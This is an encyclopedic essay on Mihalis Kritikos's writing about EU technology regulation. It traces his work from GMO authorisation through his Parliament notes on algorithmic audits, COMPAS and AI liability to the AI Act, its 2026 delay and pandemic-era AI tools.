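# Mihalis Kritikos on AI ethics and European AI law

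## From the law of biotechnology to the ethics of algorithms, up to 2018

Mihalis Kritikos is a Greek legal scholar who studies how the European Union regulates new technologies. He wrote about AI for the European Parliament before the EU had a general law on it. He has since moved to the European Commission, the EU's executive, where he works on the ethics of AI research and has been secretary of its ethics advisory group since 2024. The EU's general law on AI is now the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which bans a few uses of AI, places heavy duties on uses it classes as high-risk, and places few or no duties on most others.

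Kritikos worked on the regulation of genetically modified crops before AI, and his objections to the EU's rules on those crops bear directly on his later proposals for algorithms.

### The book on genetically modified organisms

In his doctoral thesis in law at the London School of Economics, *Institutions and Science in the Authorization of GMO Releases*, Kritikos (2007) examined how the EU decides whether a company may release a genetically modified organism (GMO) into the environment. Under the Deliberate Release Directive of 1990 and its 2001 successor, the company must apply for a permit and regulators must assess the risk case by case. Kritikos drew on documents and on interviews with regulators, risk assessors, public interest groups and biotechnology experts.

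The thesis and the book that grew out of it share a subtitle, "The False Promise of Proceduralism". Proceduralism here means that lawmakers who cannot agree on how much risk is acceptable agree on a procedure instead, and trust it to give every relevant view a hearing. Kritikos concluded that the GMO procedure failed to do this. Although it formally left room for open deliberation, the authorities accepted only the opinions of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific agency for food, as evidence, which limited both who took part and what they could raise. He also questioned the scheme's assumption that the science was objective, partly because private industry produced so much of the underlying research. He objected that the EU had left the procedure incomplete, without guarantees that ethical or economic objections would count, but he did not reject procedures as such.

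Palgrave published the book in November 2017. In an academic review, *EU Policy Making on GMOs*, Lieberman (2020) highlighted three mistakes that Kritikos attributes to the EU: it put uniform rules above national variation, favoured expert advice over cultural knowledge, and used procedure to make up for a lack of social integration. Lieberman also noted that Kritikos had not updated the text since his doctorate, but thought the message was still relevant because the legislation had hardly changed either. That seems too generous, because a 2015 directive lets member states ban the cultivation of an authorised crop on socio-economic and other grounds, which meets part of Kritikos's complaint.

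Kritikos taught at the LSE and the University of Exeter before he first joined the Commission. He handled ethical issues there in the review of projects under FP7, the EU's research funding programme for 2007 to 2013, according to a biography from that period, *Dr. Mihail Kritikos*. He therefore had first-hand experience of the kind of ethics review that he would criticise in 2018. HDR UK, the British health data institute, also lists posts at the European Institute of Public Administration and at the law firm White and Case, where he was a senior associate in EU regulatory and environmental affairs. By June 2016 he was writing for the Parliament.

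### How a paper for the Parliament comes about

The European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS) is the Parliament's in-house research department. It answers questions from individual members and writes background papers for all of them, and it describes its analysis as "independent, objective and authoritative". One of its units serves the Panel for the Future of Science and Technology (STOA), a group of members of the Parliament. The panel has existed in some form since 1987, and STOA (2024) gives its size as 27 members.

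Parliamentary committees and individual members propose subjects for study. The Panel weighs each proposal for its relevance to the Parliament's work, its scientific interest, its strategic importance and the evidence available. According to STOA's *Projects* page, the Panel may accept, modify, merge or reject proposals. The unit then usually hires outside researchers, such as universities, laboratories or consultancies. The "administrator responsible" is the official in the unit who manages such a study but doesn't write it, so the views in it are those of the outside authors. For example, Bird, Fox-Skelly and colleagues at the University of the West of England wrote a 2020 study of AI ethics that the unit managed.

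The four "What if" notes discussed below, by contrast, are direct evidence of what Kritikos thought, because he signed them as their author. Each note in the series examines, in a couple of pages, what one possible technological development would mean for EU policy. EPRS and STOA papers of both kinds carry a disclaimer that the content is the author's responsibility and not the official position of the Parliament. The Parliament takes positions when its elected members vote, and a research service that appeared to speak for it could hardly serve political groups that disagree.

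This arrangement also makes influence hard to trace. EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*, a survey of bodies that assess technology for parliaments, explains that legislation seldom quotes studies and that policymakers draw on many sources at once. The European Parliament (2020) did list the last of the 2018 notes in a report, among the papers to which it had regard. This shows that the drafters knew of the note, but not that it changed anything they wrote.

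Kritikos used a working method from an earlier project in the notes. The Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee had asked STOA to study the ethics of robots and other computer-controlled machines, and *How will robots change our lives?* (van Woensel, Kurrer and Kritikos, 2016) describes the method. Experts first surveyed technical trends, then wrote scenarios reaching as far as 2050 and identified what might go wrong in them. In the last phase, called "legal backcasting", the team worked backwards from these scenarios to identify which existing laws legislators would need to revise. The resulting briefing (EPRS, 2016) covered seven policy areas and named the issues, the committees concerned and the legislation to revisit for each. It left open whether the answer should be a new law or soft law, meaning non-binding instruments such as guidelines, codes of conduct and standards.

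### Law, technology and ethics: June to September 2018

Three notes from the summer of 2018 make up one argument. Kritikos (2018), in *What if technologies shaped the law?*, began with how technology regulates conduct, drawing on the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's argument that computer code does this much as statutes do. A car can be built not to start until the driver fastens the seat belt, and a drone's software can keep it out of a no-fly zone. In both cases, the technology prevents people from breaking the rule. Gene editing and autonomous machines have also forced lawyers to reconsider what they mean by autonomy and privacy. Kritikos feared that enforcement through code would weaken the EU's ability to supervise and shift responsibility from the state to the individual user. He also saw law shaping technology, and traced the troubled course of crop biotechnology in Europe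 partly to the EU's centralised, expert-driven rules on GMOs.

If legal categories shift while lawmakers deliberate, lawmakers who wait for the technology to settle will act too late. In *What if law shaped technologies?*, Kritikos (2018) therefore collected instruments that let lawmakers act early and correct the law later. A sunset clause forces legislators to revisit a rule after a fixed period. A regulatory sandbox gives firms a limited time to test a product under looser rules. Finance used sandboxes first, and Kritikos thought driverless cars might follow, a theme that returned in STOA's *Artificial intelligence ante portas* (2019). He also pointed to the precautionary principle, but he stated it in a very strong form, as a demand that policy allow no possible harm, which no technology could meet if the demand were read literally.

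His instruments included the opinions and guidelines of EU agencies, among them EFSA. Many of these documents are not binding, but he considered them authoritative because they are specific, written by experts and based on evidence. In the book, he had blamed the Commission's reliance on EFSA's opinions for shutting out everyone else's concerns, whereas in the note he treated the agencies' expertise as a strength. Both views can be right if an agency adjusts technical details and someone else decides which risks are worth taking, but Kritikos did not make this distinction in the note.

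Steering a technology early also requires a standard for where it should go, and Kritikos (2018) argued in *What if technologies challenged our ethical norms?* that these standards change too. Wearable cameras make the usual rules on informed consent and anonymity harder to apply, and robots make it harder to determine who acted and who is responsible. He also cited research in which people facing a hard moral dilemma chose the utilitarian answer more often on a smartphone than on a personal computer.

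Kritikos criticised the ethics checklists that researchers seeking EU funding must satisfy before they start. He thought these lists were increasingly incomplete because they treat morality as fixed. He preferred "ethics by design", which means building ethical requirements into a system from the first design stage instead of checking them at the end. He also wanted procedures that settle conflicts between values in context, without ranking principles beforehand, and suggested ethics audits or follow-ups during projects. He praised the Parliament's resolution on robotics, with its codes for engineers and ethics committees, as a step in this direction. However, somebody must still choose between values when a procedure does not rank them, and in this respect his proposal comes close to the proceduralism he had criticised in the case of GMOs.

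### Can an algorithm be ethical?

In November, *What if algorithms could abide by ethical principles?* (Kritikos, 2018) applied this thinking to software that helps to decide who gets a loan, a job or bail. Kritikos traced bias to developers' choices about which data to include or leave out and how much weight to give each component. Biased or incomplete data produce a flawed statistical model, and a system that learns from them can repeat and deepen old prejudices without anyone noticing. His examples include Volkswagen's software, which cut nitrogen oxide emissions only during official tests, and policing software that often seems biased against black people. The Volkswagen case involved deception, whereas a risk score can treat groups unequally without anyone intending it.

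Kritikos thought that publishing the code would not solve the problem. Companies own their algorithms, and intellectual property law may limit what outsiders can see. Privacy is also an obstacle. Even if the code were fully disclosed, most of the people affected would not understand it. He thought it might help that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision.

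There was also no established procedure for certifying the ethics of an algorithm, partly because there were no agreed standards to certify against. Without such standards, a certificate mainly reflects the certifier's own idea of fairness. Tools and services intended to check algorithms for fairness had nonetheless begun to appear, including Facebook's Fairness Flow and Pymetrics's Audit-AI.

Kritikos proposed two instruments to fill the gap. An algorithmic impact assessment is a structured study of whom a system may harm and how, made before the system is used. An audit examines a system, or the way an organisation uses it, against stated criteria, and is ideally done by someone other than the developer. He wrote that audits "may need to become a legal requirement". Ethics committees, accreditation bodies and certification agencies would carry them out in sensitive or safety-critical fields,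 investigate suspected violations of rights, and consider whether an algorithm has any legitimate place in a setting such as criminal sentencing. Slides from STOA's *Algorithmic decision-making* (2020) later added details to these proposals, including mitigation plans, public participation, regular renewal and possibly a European body to audit the most sensitive assessments.

### The COMPAS example

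Kritikos illustrated the stakes with COMPAS, a commercial program that scores US defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts, where "higher risk" means a score of 5 or more.

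| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, higher-risk score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, higher-risk score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of higher-risk group with a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

The false positive rate is the share of defendants with no new arrest whom COMPAS had rated as higher risk. It was 45 per cent for black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23 per cent for white defendants (349 of 1,488). Among defendants who were arrested again, COMPAS had rated white defendants as lower risk more often than black defendants, so the false negative rate was higher for white defendants.

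The developer, Northpointe, rejected the charge of bias. In its *Response to ProPublica*, published under its later name, equivant, the company blamed statistical errors and argued that a higher-risk score meant roughly the same chance of a new arrest for either race, as the last row of the table shows. A rejoinder by criminologists, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, likewise concluded that ProPublica had failed to show racial bias. ProPublica stood by its work, replying in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score even after its journalists adjusted for age, gender, criminal history and later offending.

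Much of this quarrel is about arithmetic that neither side could escape. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that the two standards of fairness conflict whenever the groups reoffend at different rates. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the share of its higher-risk members who do so, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates. Then:

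FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In the Florida data, the reoffending rate, p, was 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. Suppose that 60 per cent of the people a score flagged in each group went on to reoffend, and that the score missed 35 per cent of reoffenders in each. The formula still gives a false positive rate of 45 per cent for black defendants and 28 per cent for white defendants. Equalising the error rates would instead make the score's predictions less accurate for the white defendants it flagged. With a false positive rate of 33 per cent and a false negative rate of 35 per cent in both groups, a higher-risk score would mean a 67 per cent chance of reoffending for a black defendant and 56 per cent for a white one.

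Kritikos reported ProPublica's finding as evidence of racial bias and mentioned neither Northpointe's reply nor Chouldechova's proof, though both were public by then. The omission weakens the example, but the case still supports his larger point about transparency fairly well. Northpointe kept its calculations secret, and none of the 137 questions behind the scores asked about race. ProPublica found the disparity as an auditor would, by comparing scores with outcomes.

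An auditor can establish every figure in the table and check whether the gap persists at another cut-off. It did when ProPublica counted only the "high" scores, as black defendants with no new arrest were three times as likely as white ones to have received one. An auditor can also warn that an arrest is an imperfect measure of crime, so uneven policing may distort p. But no audit can determine which of the rates ought to be equal. Equal false positive rates protect people who will not reoffend from bearing a heavier burden because of their group, while equal predictive value lets a judge read the same score the same way for everyone. Philosophers and statisticians still disagree, and *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. Chouldechova regards fairness as a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and adds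 that the harm depends on what a court does with the score. A high score that brings someone drug treatment has a different effect from one that lengthens a sentence. Angwin and colleagues found that a Wisconsin judge who had seen a man's COMPAS scores rejected a plea deal for a year in county jail and imposed two years in state prison.

Kritikos did want auditors to ask whether such a use is legitimate. In the same note he also asked who should choose the principles and decide their weight, but he gave no answer. He would have entrusted the audits to expert committees and certifiers. If they also choose the measure of fairness, they will settle a political question as if it were a technical one, much as he had accused the EU of doing with GMOs.

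## The 2019 briefing, the 2020 ethics study and the road to the AI Act

In March 2019, four months after his note on ethical algorithms, STOA published Kritikos's *Artificial Intelligence ante portas* ("AI at the gates"). He wrote the seven-page briefing alone, and it covered AI law as a whole for members of the Parliament. His claim that AI had developed in Europe in a "regulatory void" is overstated, because he also cited the GDPR and financial rules that require investment firms to give details of the algorithms behind their trades. The EU did lack a general law on AI, and he went through the problems that such a law would have to solve.

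### The problems in the 2019 briefing

Kritikos started with the definition of AI, since a law must state what it covers. Governments and experts had proposed many definitions but had not agreed on one. Some were too broad, and others fitted only one sector. He thought a broad definition could work if it named no particular technique and relied on criteria such as a system's autonomy and function. If that did not work, he suggested sunset clauses, experimental legislation and delegated acts. Delegated acts let the Commission adjust parts of a law without a full legislative procedure.

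The AI Act combines both approaches. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with varying levels of autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. It also lets the Commission amend the list of high-risk uses by delegated act. While the Act was still under negotiation, Kritikos (2023) again put the definition first among the regulatory challenges in his talk slides, *Ethical aspects of AI*.

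The next problem was whether to make robots legal persons. If a robot that learns from experience injures someone in a way its maker could not foresee, the victim may struggle to show who caused the harm. Making the robot a legal person, as the law does with companies, would give the victim a defendant and could limit the owner's liability. In its 2017 resolution on robotics, the Parliament had suggested such a status in the long term for the most sophisticated robots. Kritikos gave the case for it but leaned against it. He doubted that robots met the traditional criteria for personhood, and he quoted experts who thought the idea was based on an exaggerated view of what robots can do. A robot also owns nothing, so it can pay damages only if someone has put money aside for it. The compulsory insurance and compensation fund in the same resolution would pay victims just as well without making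 the robot a person.

On accountability, Kritikos added to his 2018 doubts about publishing an algorithm's code. Publication does not prove that an organisation used the code for a given decision, or that the code behaved as its programmers intended. He therefore preferred a right to explanation, under which people would learn how a system had reached a decision about them, what their data had contributed, and how long the organisation would keep the data. Companies can object that such an explanation reveals trade secrets, which a separate EU directive protects. Kritikos asked lawmakers to balance the right to explanation against the protection of trade secrets but did not propose a rule for doing so.

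He also left open whether the manufacturer or the user should pay when an AI system proposes a plan that turns out to be harmful, and called for a "proportionate civil liability regime" that would divide responsibility among designers, manufacturers, service providers and end users. On data protection, he warned that AI can identify people in data that once counted as anonymous, and can find and exploit their individual weaknesses. Developers want large datasets, but EU law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need. Kritikos held that any policy to encourage the flow of data must respect that limit.

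### How law and ethics should combine

Kritikos proposed different roles for law and ethics. Binding law would oblige developers to respect human rights and keep "uninterrupted human control" over their systems, and organisations that use AI would remain liable for the damage it causes. Soft law, such as technology assessments and ethics audits of systems in operation, would deal with developments that legislators cannot predict. As in 2018, he also recommended ethics by design. He took most of the values for it from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, but also suggested new ones, including a right not to be measured and, with care robots in mind, a right to meaningful human contact, neither of which is in the AI Act.

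The scheme is less clear about what legislators should do. Kritikos called a comprehensive regulatory response "essential", then asked legislators to consider carefully whether AI-assisted decisions needed specific regulation. The two statements are compatible if a comprehensive response can consist of existing laws, soft law and a few additions. Other passages are harder to reconcile. He wrote that the EU needed to introduce a right of appeal against AI-based decisions, but later treated that right as an open question. He listed ethics audits among the soft-law instruments, but also repeated his 2018 view that the law might have to require them. A member of the Parliament could have quoted him for or against compulsory audits. Background papers for a divided parliament tend to keep options open, but here the reader cannot tell which option Kritikos preferred.

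### The ethics study of March 2020

A year later STOA published a much longer work, *The ethics of artificial intelligence* (Bird, Fox-Skelly and colleagues, 2020). Six researchers at the University of the West of England wrote it, and Kritikos managed it. Eva Kaili, the Greek member who chaired STOA at the time, had proposed the subject.

The study first mapped the ethical problems that AI raises for society, human psychology, the financial system, the law and the environment. It then used a scoping review, which surveys what exists on a subject without testing a hypothesis, to cover the main sets of ethical principles for AI worldwide, including what harms they addressed and, where possible, who had funded each one. The study also drew on interviews with two specialists, and examined healthcare robots, autonomous vehicles and weapons in more detail. These case studies found that investigators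 of crashes involving self-driving cars had no agreed standards or procedures, and that manufacturers outside California did not have to log near misses.

The main yardstick was a set of ethics guidelines by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, 52 experts whom the Commission had appointed in 2018. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *The ethics of artificial intelligence* (2020), a four-page options brief drawn from the study, compares these guidelines with the problems that the authors had found:

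| Issue | What the guidelines covered | What they left out |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Energy use of data centres, environmental impact assessment | Whether "prevention of harm" extends to resource depletion and polluting energy sources |
| Sharing of benefits | Non-discrimination, accessibility, broader effects on society | Who receives the profits, data and solutions |
| Workers behind AI | Education for future jobs, tracing of data and test methods | Hidden, insecure or harmful work, such as labelling data or viewing violent content |
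| Finance | Beneficial uses | Accidental damage to markets, AI-assisted financial crime |

The brief's environmental section wrongly puts the emissions from developing one language-processing system at roughly 1.5 times a car's lifetime emissions, citing a 2019 paper by Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum. The paper's figures were about 78,000 pounds of carbon dioxide for the system and 126,000 for the car, a ratio of about 0.6. Despite this error, the gap in the guidelines is real.

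The options included energy reporting, retraining for displaced workers, possible taxes on AI, and a declaration that AI is not a private good. Two others concerned the design of regulation. Developers could bear the burden of proof, having to demonstrate safety, environmental care or public benefit by methods they chose themselves. A single regulatory body could also give national regulators "prescriptive guidance" to prevent conflicting standards. These two options are in tension, since the second would centrally set more of the methods that the first leaves to companies. The AI Act adopts a weaker version of each. Providers of high-risk systems must show before sale that they meet the Act's requirements, but need not show any public benefit. National authorities do most of the enforcement, while the Commission's AI Office supervises the general-purpose models that underlie products such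 as chatbots.

Kritikos (2020) assessed the study that July in *Mapping the AI ethics initiatives terrain*. He saw a growing consensus that AI should be accountable and open to audit, but also described the field as fragmented. Both can be true, because organisations may endorse the same principle but disagree about who must act on it. Among the options, he singled out those on sharing the benefits of AI and on the people whose labour goes into it. He was cautious overall, calling the study a "useful starting point" that could help policymakers find common ground.

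### Blockchain as a tool for ethical AI

In *What if blockchain could guarantee ethical AI?* (Kritikos, 2020), published that December, he looked for a technical way to put such principles into practice. A blockchain is a ledger that many parties hold copies of. Each block of entries carries a cryptographic fingerprint of the block before it, so altering an old entry breaks the chain, and the other copies expose the change. Kritikos reasoned that if developers recorded their training data, variables and processing steps this way, auditors could trace what had gone into a decision and remove faulty data, and people could see how organisations used their data. He proposed EU-wide pilot platforms to combine blockchain and AI.

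He went too far in suggesting that blockchain could help to ensure that data are "bias-free". A ledger can show that a record has not changed since it was entered, but not that it was accurate or fair to begin with. A blockchain of arrests, for example, would preserve the effects of uneven policing. The ledger would not solve the "AI black box problem", as he hoped it would, because a complete list of inputs does not explain how a model with millions of parameters weighed them. Permanent records also create a legal difficulty, because the GDPR lets people have their personal data corrected and in some cases erased.

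A more modest version of the idea, which addresses a problem from his 2019 briefing, is that a company could record a fingerprint of an approved model in the ledger and log which version made each decision. If the company logged honestly, an auditor could then check whether that version was the approved one. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs but does not prescribe blockchain.

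### The Parliament's report of October 2020

The EU treaties give the Commission the right to propose laws, but the Parliament can ask it to propose one. The Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee drafted such a request in the *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020). The Spanish member Ibán García del Blanco was in charge of the text as rapporteur. The report's preamble names five STOA papers. Kritikos wrote two of them, the 2018 note on algorithms and the 2019 briefing, and managed at least one other, the University of the West of England study.

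The committee took a firmer position than he had. Its members wrote that common ethical principles are only effective "where they are also enshrined in law" and where someone is responsible for checking compliance. They considered the expert group's guidelines a good starting point, but not enough to ensure that developers act fairly. They wanted soft law only where legislation would be premature, and ethics by design to be central to the new rules.

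The overlap with Kritikos's briefing is obvious, but the preamble also lists EU treaties and directives, OECD principles and earlier resolutions of the Parliament, any of which could have supplied the same ideas. The Parliament had called for ethics by design in February 2019, a month before the briefing, as Kritikos reported there. He also took some of his text from the Parliament's 2017 resolution on robotics. His demand that humans be able to understand an AI system's computations, his "black box" to record a robot's decisions and his list of values for an ethical framework all follow it closely. So when the committee cited him in 2020, it was partly citing the Parliament's own earlier positions.

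Better evidence of influence would be a draft that changed after members had read his work, or a distinctive idea of his that appeared in a resolution for the first time. Kritikos says he helped draft more than 15 parliamentary reports and resolutions on new technologies. That would be a more direct way to influence them than being cited, but it is not clear which passages came from him.

### His proposals and the AI Act

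The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Parliament and the member states reached a political deal on it in December 2023. In *European Agreement on Artificial Intelligence*, Kritikos (2023) welcomed a historic convergence of the EU institutions. By then he worked for the Commission, though he signed his newspaper columns as a fellow of the Greek think tank ELIAMEP. Four of his 2019 proposals have counterparts in the Act as adopted in 2024.

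**Human oversight.** Under Article 14, a high-risk system must allow the people in charge to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. This is narrower than the uninterrupted control that Kritikos had asked for, because it applies only to high-risk systems and the degree of oversight depends on the risk. In *Κάν' το όπως η Ιταλία* ("Do it like Italy"; Kritikos, 2025), he praised an Italian law that goes further, barring judges and doctors from delegating decisions to AI and setting prison terms of up to five years for malicious uses. In 2019, by contrast, he had favoured soft law for much of the field.

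Article 27 of the AI Act requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. They must identify who may be harmed and how, set out what they will do if harm occurs, and send the results to the authorities. The duty applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Kritikos had wanted impact assessments to be part of all efforts to control autonomous, self-learning systems. He had also wanted outside audits, but the Act lets providers check their own compliance for most of the high-risk uses it lists.

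**Explanation.** Article 86 of the AI Act comes closest to his proposal. Someone seriously and adversely affected by a decision can ask the organisation that made it to explain what part a high-risk system played and the main elements of the decision. The Act lets authorities inspect source code under strict conditions but requires them to keep trade secrets confidential. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the GDPR that an Austrian woman refused a phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled to an understandable account of how the credit agency had used her data. Under the ruling, a company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to a court or regulator, which then strikes the balance that Kritikos had left open in 2019.

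In 2019 Kritikos only asked whether the law should allow regulatory sandboxes. Article 57 of the AI Act now obliges every member state to have at least one. Firms that follow the agreed plan in good faith escape fines under the Act but remain liable for harm to others. *Η Ελλάδα απέναντι στην πρόκληση του AI Act* ("Greece and the challenge of the AI Act"; Kritikos, 2026) discusses Greece's planned sandbox. It is his most developed writing on the Act and his most specific on sandboxes to that point. He insisted that sandboxes are not exempt from the law and should remain the exception. British critics had complained that small firms struggled to get into financial sandboxes, and in Singapore some companies had used them mainly for publicity. He also warned that powerful firms may gain too much influence over their supervisors, and that a product may fail once it leaves the protected setting.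 His conditions for sandboxes included openness, expert staff and an assessment of effects on fundamental rights. Without them, he expected sandboxes to become either a privilege for a few strong players or "innovation theatre".

### The delayed timetable

Much of this is not yet in force. The EU amended the Act in 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI". The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to the independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The dates below come from the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

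| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models, governance and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, with enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans added by the omnibus |
| 2 August 2027 | At least one working sandbox in each member state |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring |
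| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The omnibus postponed the rules for listed high-risk uses by 16 months and those for products by 12. These rules include the duties on human oversight and impact assessment, so the earliest will apply nine years after Kritikos suggested making impact assessments compulsory. The new bans cover systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

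The delay arose partly because the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that set out how companies can comply. They published the first of these standards in October 2026. Kritikos had warned in 2019 against reducing the governance of AI to technical optimisation, and the Act now depends heavily on technical committees to define what it requires in practice.

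Critics objected to the omnibus for opposite reasons. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act too demanding and the changes mostly cosmetic, a way for Brussels to buy time. *The AI Omnibus*, a joint analysis by AlgorithmWatch and other European organisations, treats the delay as a rollback of safeguards before they had begun to apply. The second criticism carries more weight for people affected by high-risk systems during the delay, because the postponed duties do not yet protect them.

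### Robot personhood and liability

Robot personhood soon dropped off the agenda. In a separate resolution on civil liability in October 2020, the Parliament stated that AI systems need no legal personality. It asked for operators of high-risk systems to face strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, and to carry compulsory insurance. The AI Act likewise places its duties on companies, public bodies and other human organisations. This outcome matches the doubts Kritikos expressed in 2019, which many experts had raised before him.

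The "proportionate civil liability regime" exists only in part. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for victims to prove that someone's fault had led an AI system to cause harm. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. The main remaining EU measure is the new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects without proof of fault. Januschewsky (2026) explains in *Neue Produkthaftung* that faulty updates and missing security updates can also trigger liability while the manufacturer controls the software. Five days before the deadline, the Austrian government had not sent its bill to parliament.

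The directive partly answers the question Kritikos asked in 2019, since an injured person can now seek compensation from the manufacturer. It does little for the people in his 2018 note, who lose a loan or a job because of a biased score. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries but not for money the agent loses. People whose losses the directive does not cover must rely on discrimination law, data protection law or national rules on fault, under which they may have to prove what happened inside a system they cannot inspect.

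The withdrawn directive may yet have a successor. Recent incidents involving AI agents have revived the debate. Jahangir (2026) discussed it in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the Parliament who sees gaps left by the directive's withdrawal. A Green member, arguing for new rules, compared AI to a phone charger and said that nobody calls a charger innovative when it explodes in someone's house. The centrist groups disagree about bringing the directive back, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

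## Pandemic technologies and surveillance at work, 2020 to 2023

In March 2020, the month STOA published the ethics study, Kritikos began writing about AI and COVID-19. *What if we could fight coronavirus with artificial intelligence?* (Kritikos, 2020) appeared on 10 March, a day before the World Health Organization (WHO) first called the outbreak a pandemic. The note was the basis for the first chapter of a longer survey, *Ten technologies to fight coronavirus* (Kritikos, 2020), published in April. Three more notes followed in December. Kritikos is the only named author of each of the five publications. His colleague Christian Kurrer wrote a companion note, *What if smartphones could help contain Covid-19?* (Kurrer, 2020).

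### What the tools could do

The April survey covered technologies including AI, blockchain, gene editing, drones and 3D printing. Kritikos wrote that AI systems had warned of the virus spreading beyond China more than a week before international organisations released official information. Hospitals were using AI to look for signs of the disease on lung scans, and researchers were using it to search approved drugs for possible treatments. Police and other authorities were also using AI. At a Beijing railway station, a system built by the Chinese company Baidu scanned the faces and temperatures of more than 200 people a minute. Moscow used facial recognition to find recent arrivals from China who were supposed to be in quarantine.

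Kritikos accepted that an emergency can justify limits on rights, but only if they are necessary and proportionate and no milder measure would work. He was most worried about "mission creep", in which a tool introduced for an emergency stays in use afterwards. He asked for a strict reading of the public health exemptions in the GDPR, and wanted the EU's planned AI legislation to prevent lasting forms of "automated social control".

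The survey's blockchain chapter is less careful. It mentions, without objection, digital tokens as a reward for people who obey distancing rules, and suggests that privacy restrictions "may soon have to be loosened" so that governments can track the virus and companies can train their algorithms. This is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the exemptions, and Kritikos did not say which should take priority.

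One of the December notes, *What if AI-powered passenger locator forms could help stop the spread* (Kritikos, 2020), covered a system already in use at Greece's borders. Travellers filled in an online form about where they had been and where they would stay. An AI system called Eva estimated their risk and chose whom to test, given how many tests were available that day. *Does tourism affect the long term course of COVID-19 pandemic* describes how each traveller received a QR code and border staff either sent them for a test or let them through. Eva's designers later estimated that it had found 1.85 times as many asymptomatic infected travellers as random testing would have.

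Kritikos saw the appeal of such a system when tests were scarce, but he asked for an algorithmic impact assessment, thorough validation and constant monitoring by health and data protection authorities. These were largely the safeguards he had proposed in 2018, applied to a particular system. He also suggested a common European database of travellers' forms and test results, which would have made any leak or misuse more serious.

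### The evidence on lung scans

*What if artificial intelligence in medical imaging could accelerate Covid-19 treatment?* (Kritikos, 2020) was more hopeful. Software could process a CT scan in as little as 10 seconds, while a manual reading took up to 15 minutes. Kritikos thought the software could flag suspicious scans, help hospitals decide whom to treat first and predict which patients would get worse. But he warned that developers were relying on small public datasets and had no standard way to train and validate their models, and he asked whether regulators had rushed the new tools through.

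Kritikos overstated the law on consent. He wrote that patients had to give explicit consent before developers used their scans, and again before each new version of an algorithm. The GDPR also allows health data to be used without consent for public health and scientific research, under conditions set by law. Kritikos had referred to its public health exemption in April.

Other research supports his warning about data. In October 2020, two months before his note, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* showed how models that read chest X-rays could score well without recognising the disease. Many developers had taken images of infected patients from one source and images of everyone else from another. Any systematic difference between the two sources' X-rays therefore matched infection perfectly, so a model could get the right answer by learning where an image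 came from. Such a model is likely to fail on X-rays from a new hospital.

A systematic review by Roberts and colleagues, summarised in *The Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Imaging of COVID-19 Patients*, covered both X-rays and CT scans and found no model robust enough for regular clinical use. *Creating strong predictive models in oncology* counts more than 1,000 papers on detecting COVID-19 from chest X-rays alone. Results were better in a later comparison across several centres, *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*. The models it tested did about as well as radiologists, though both did worse than a PCR test and the models did less well on patients who had other illnesses. Kritikos had identified the right weakness, but his note still opened by praising the "remarkable accuracy" of AI in medical imaging.

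### From fever cameras to the home office

In the last of his December notes, *What if AI could improve thermal imaging, to help fight coronavirus?* (Kritikos, 2020), Kritikos examined the cameras that airports and office buildings had installed at their entrances to measure skin temperature from a distance. He doubted that they worked, since many infected people have no fever and others take medicine to lower it. Evidence from airports supports him. *Effectiveness of Point of Entry Health Screening Measures among Travelers* includes a study of nearly 1.6 million people screened at four Indian airports between January and September 2020. Staff identified 151 suspected cases, none of whom had COVID-19. The study's figures do not show how many infected passengers the screening missed.

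Kritikos asked whether an employer could turn someone away because of a false reading and whether companies would keep collecting biometric data after the emergency. He wanted a second measurement and a check by a health professional before anyone acted on an alarm.

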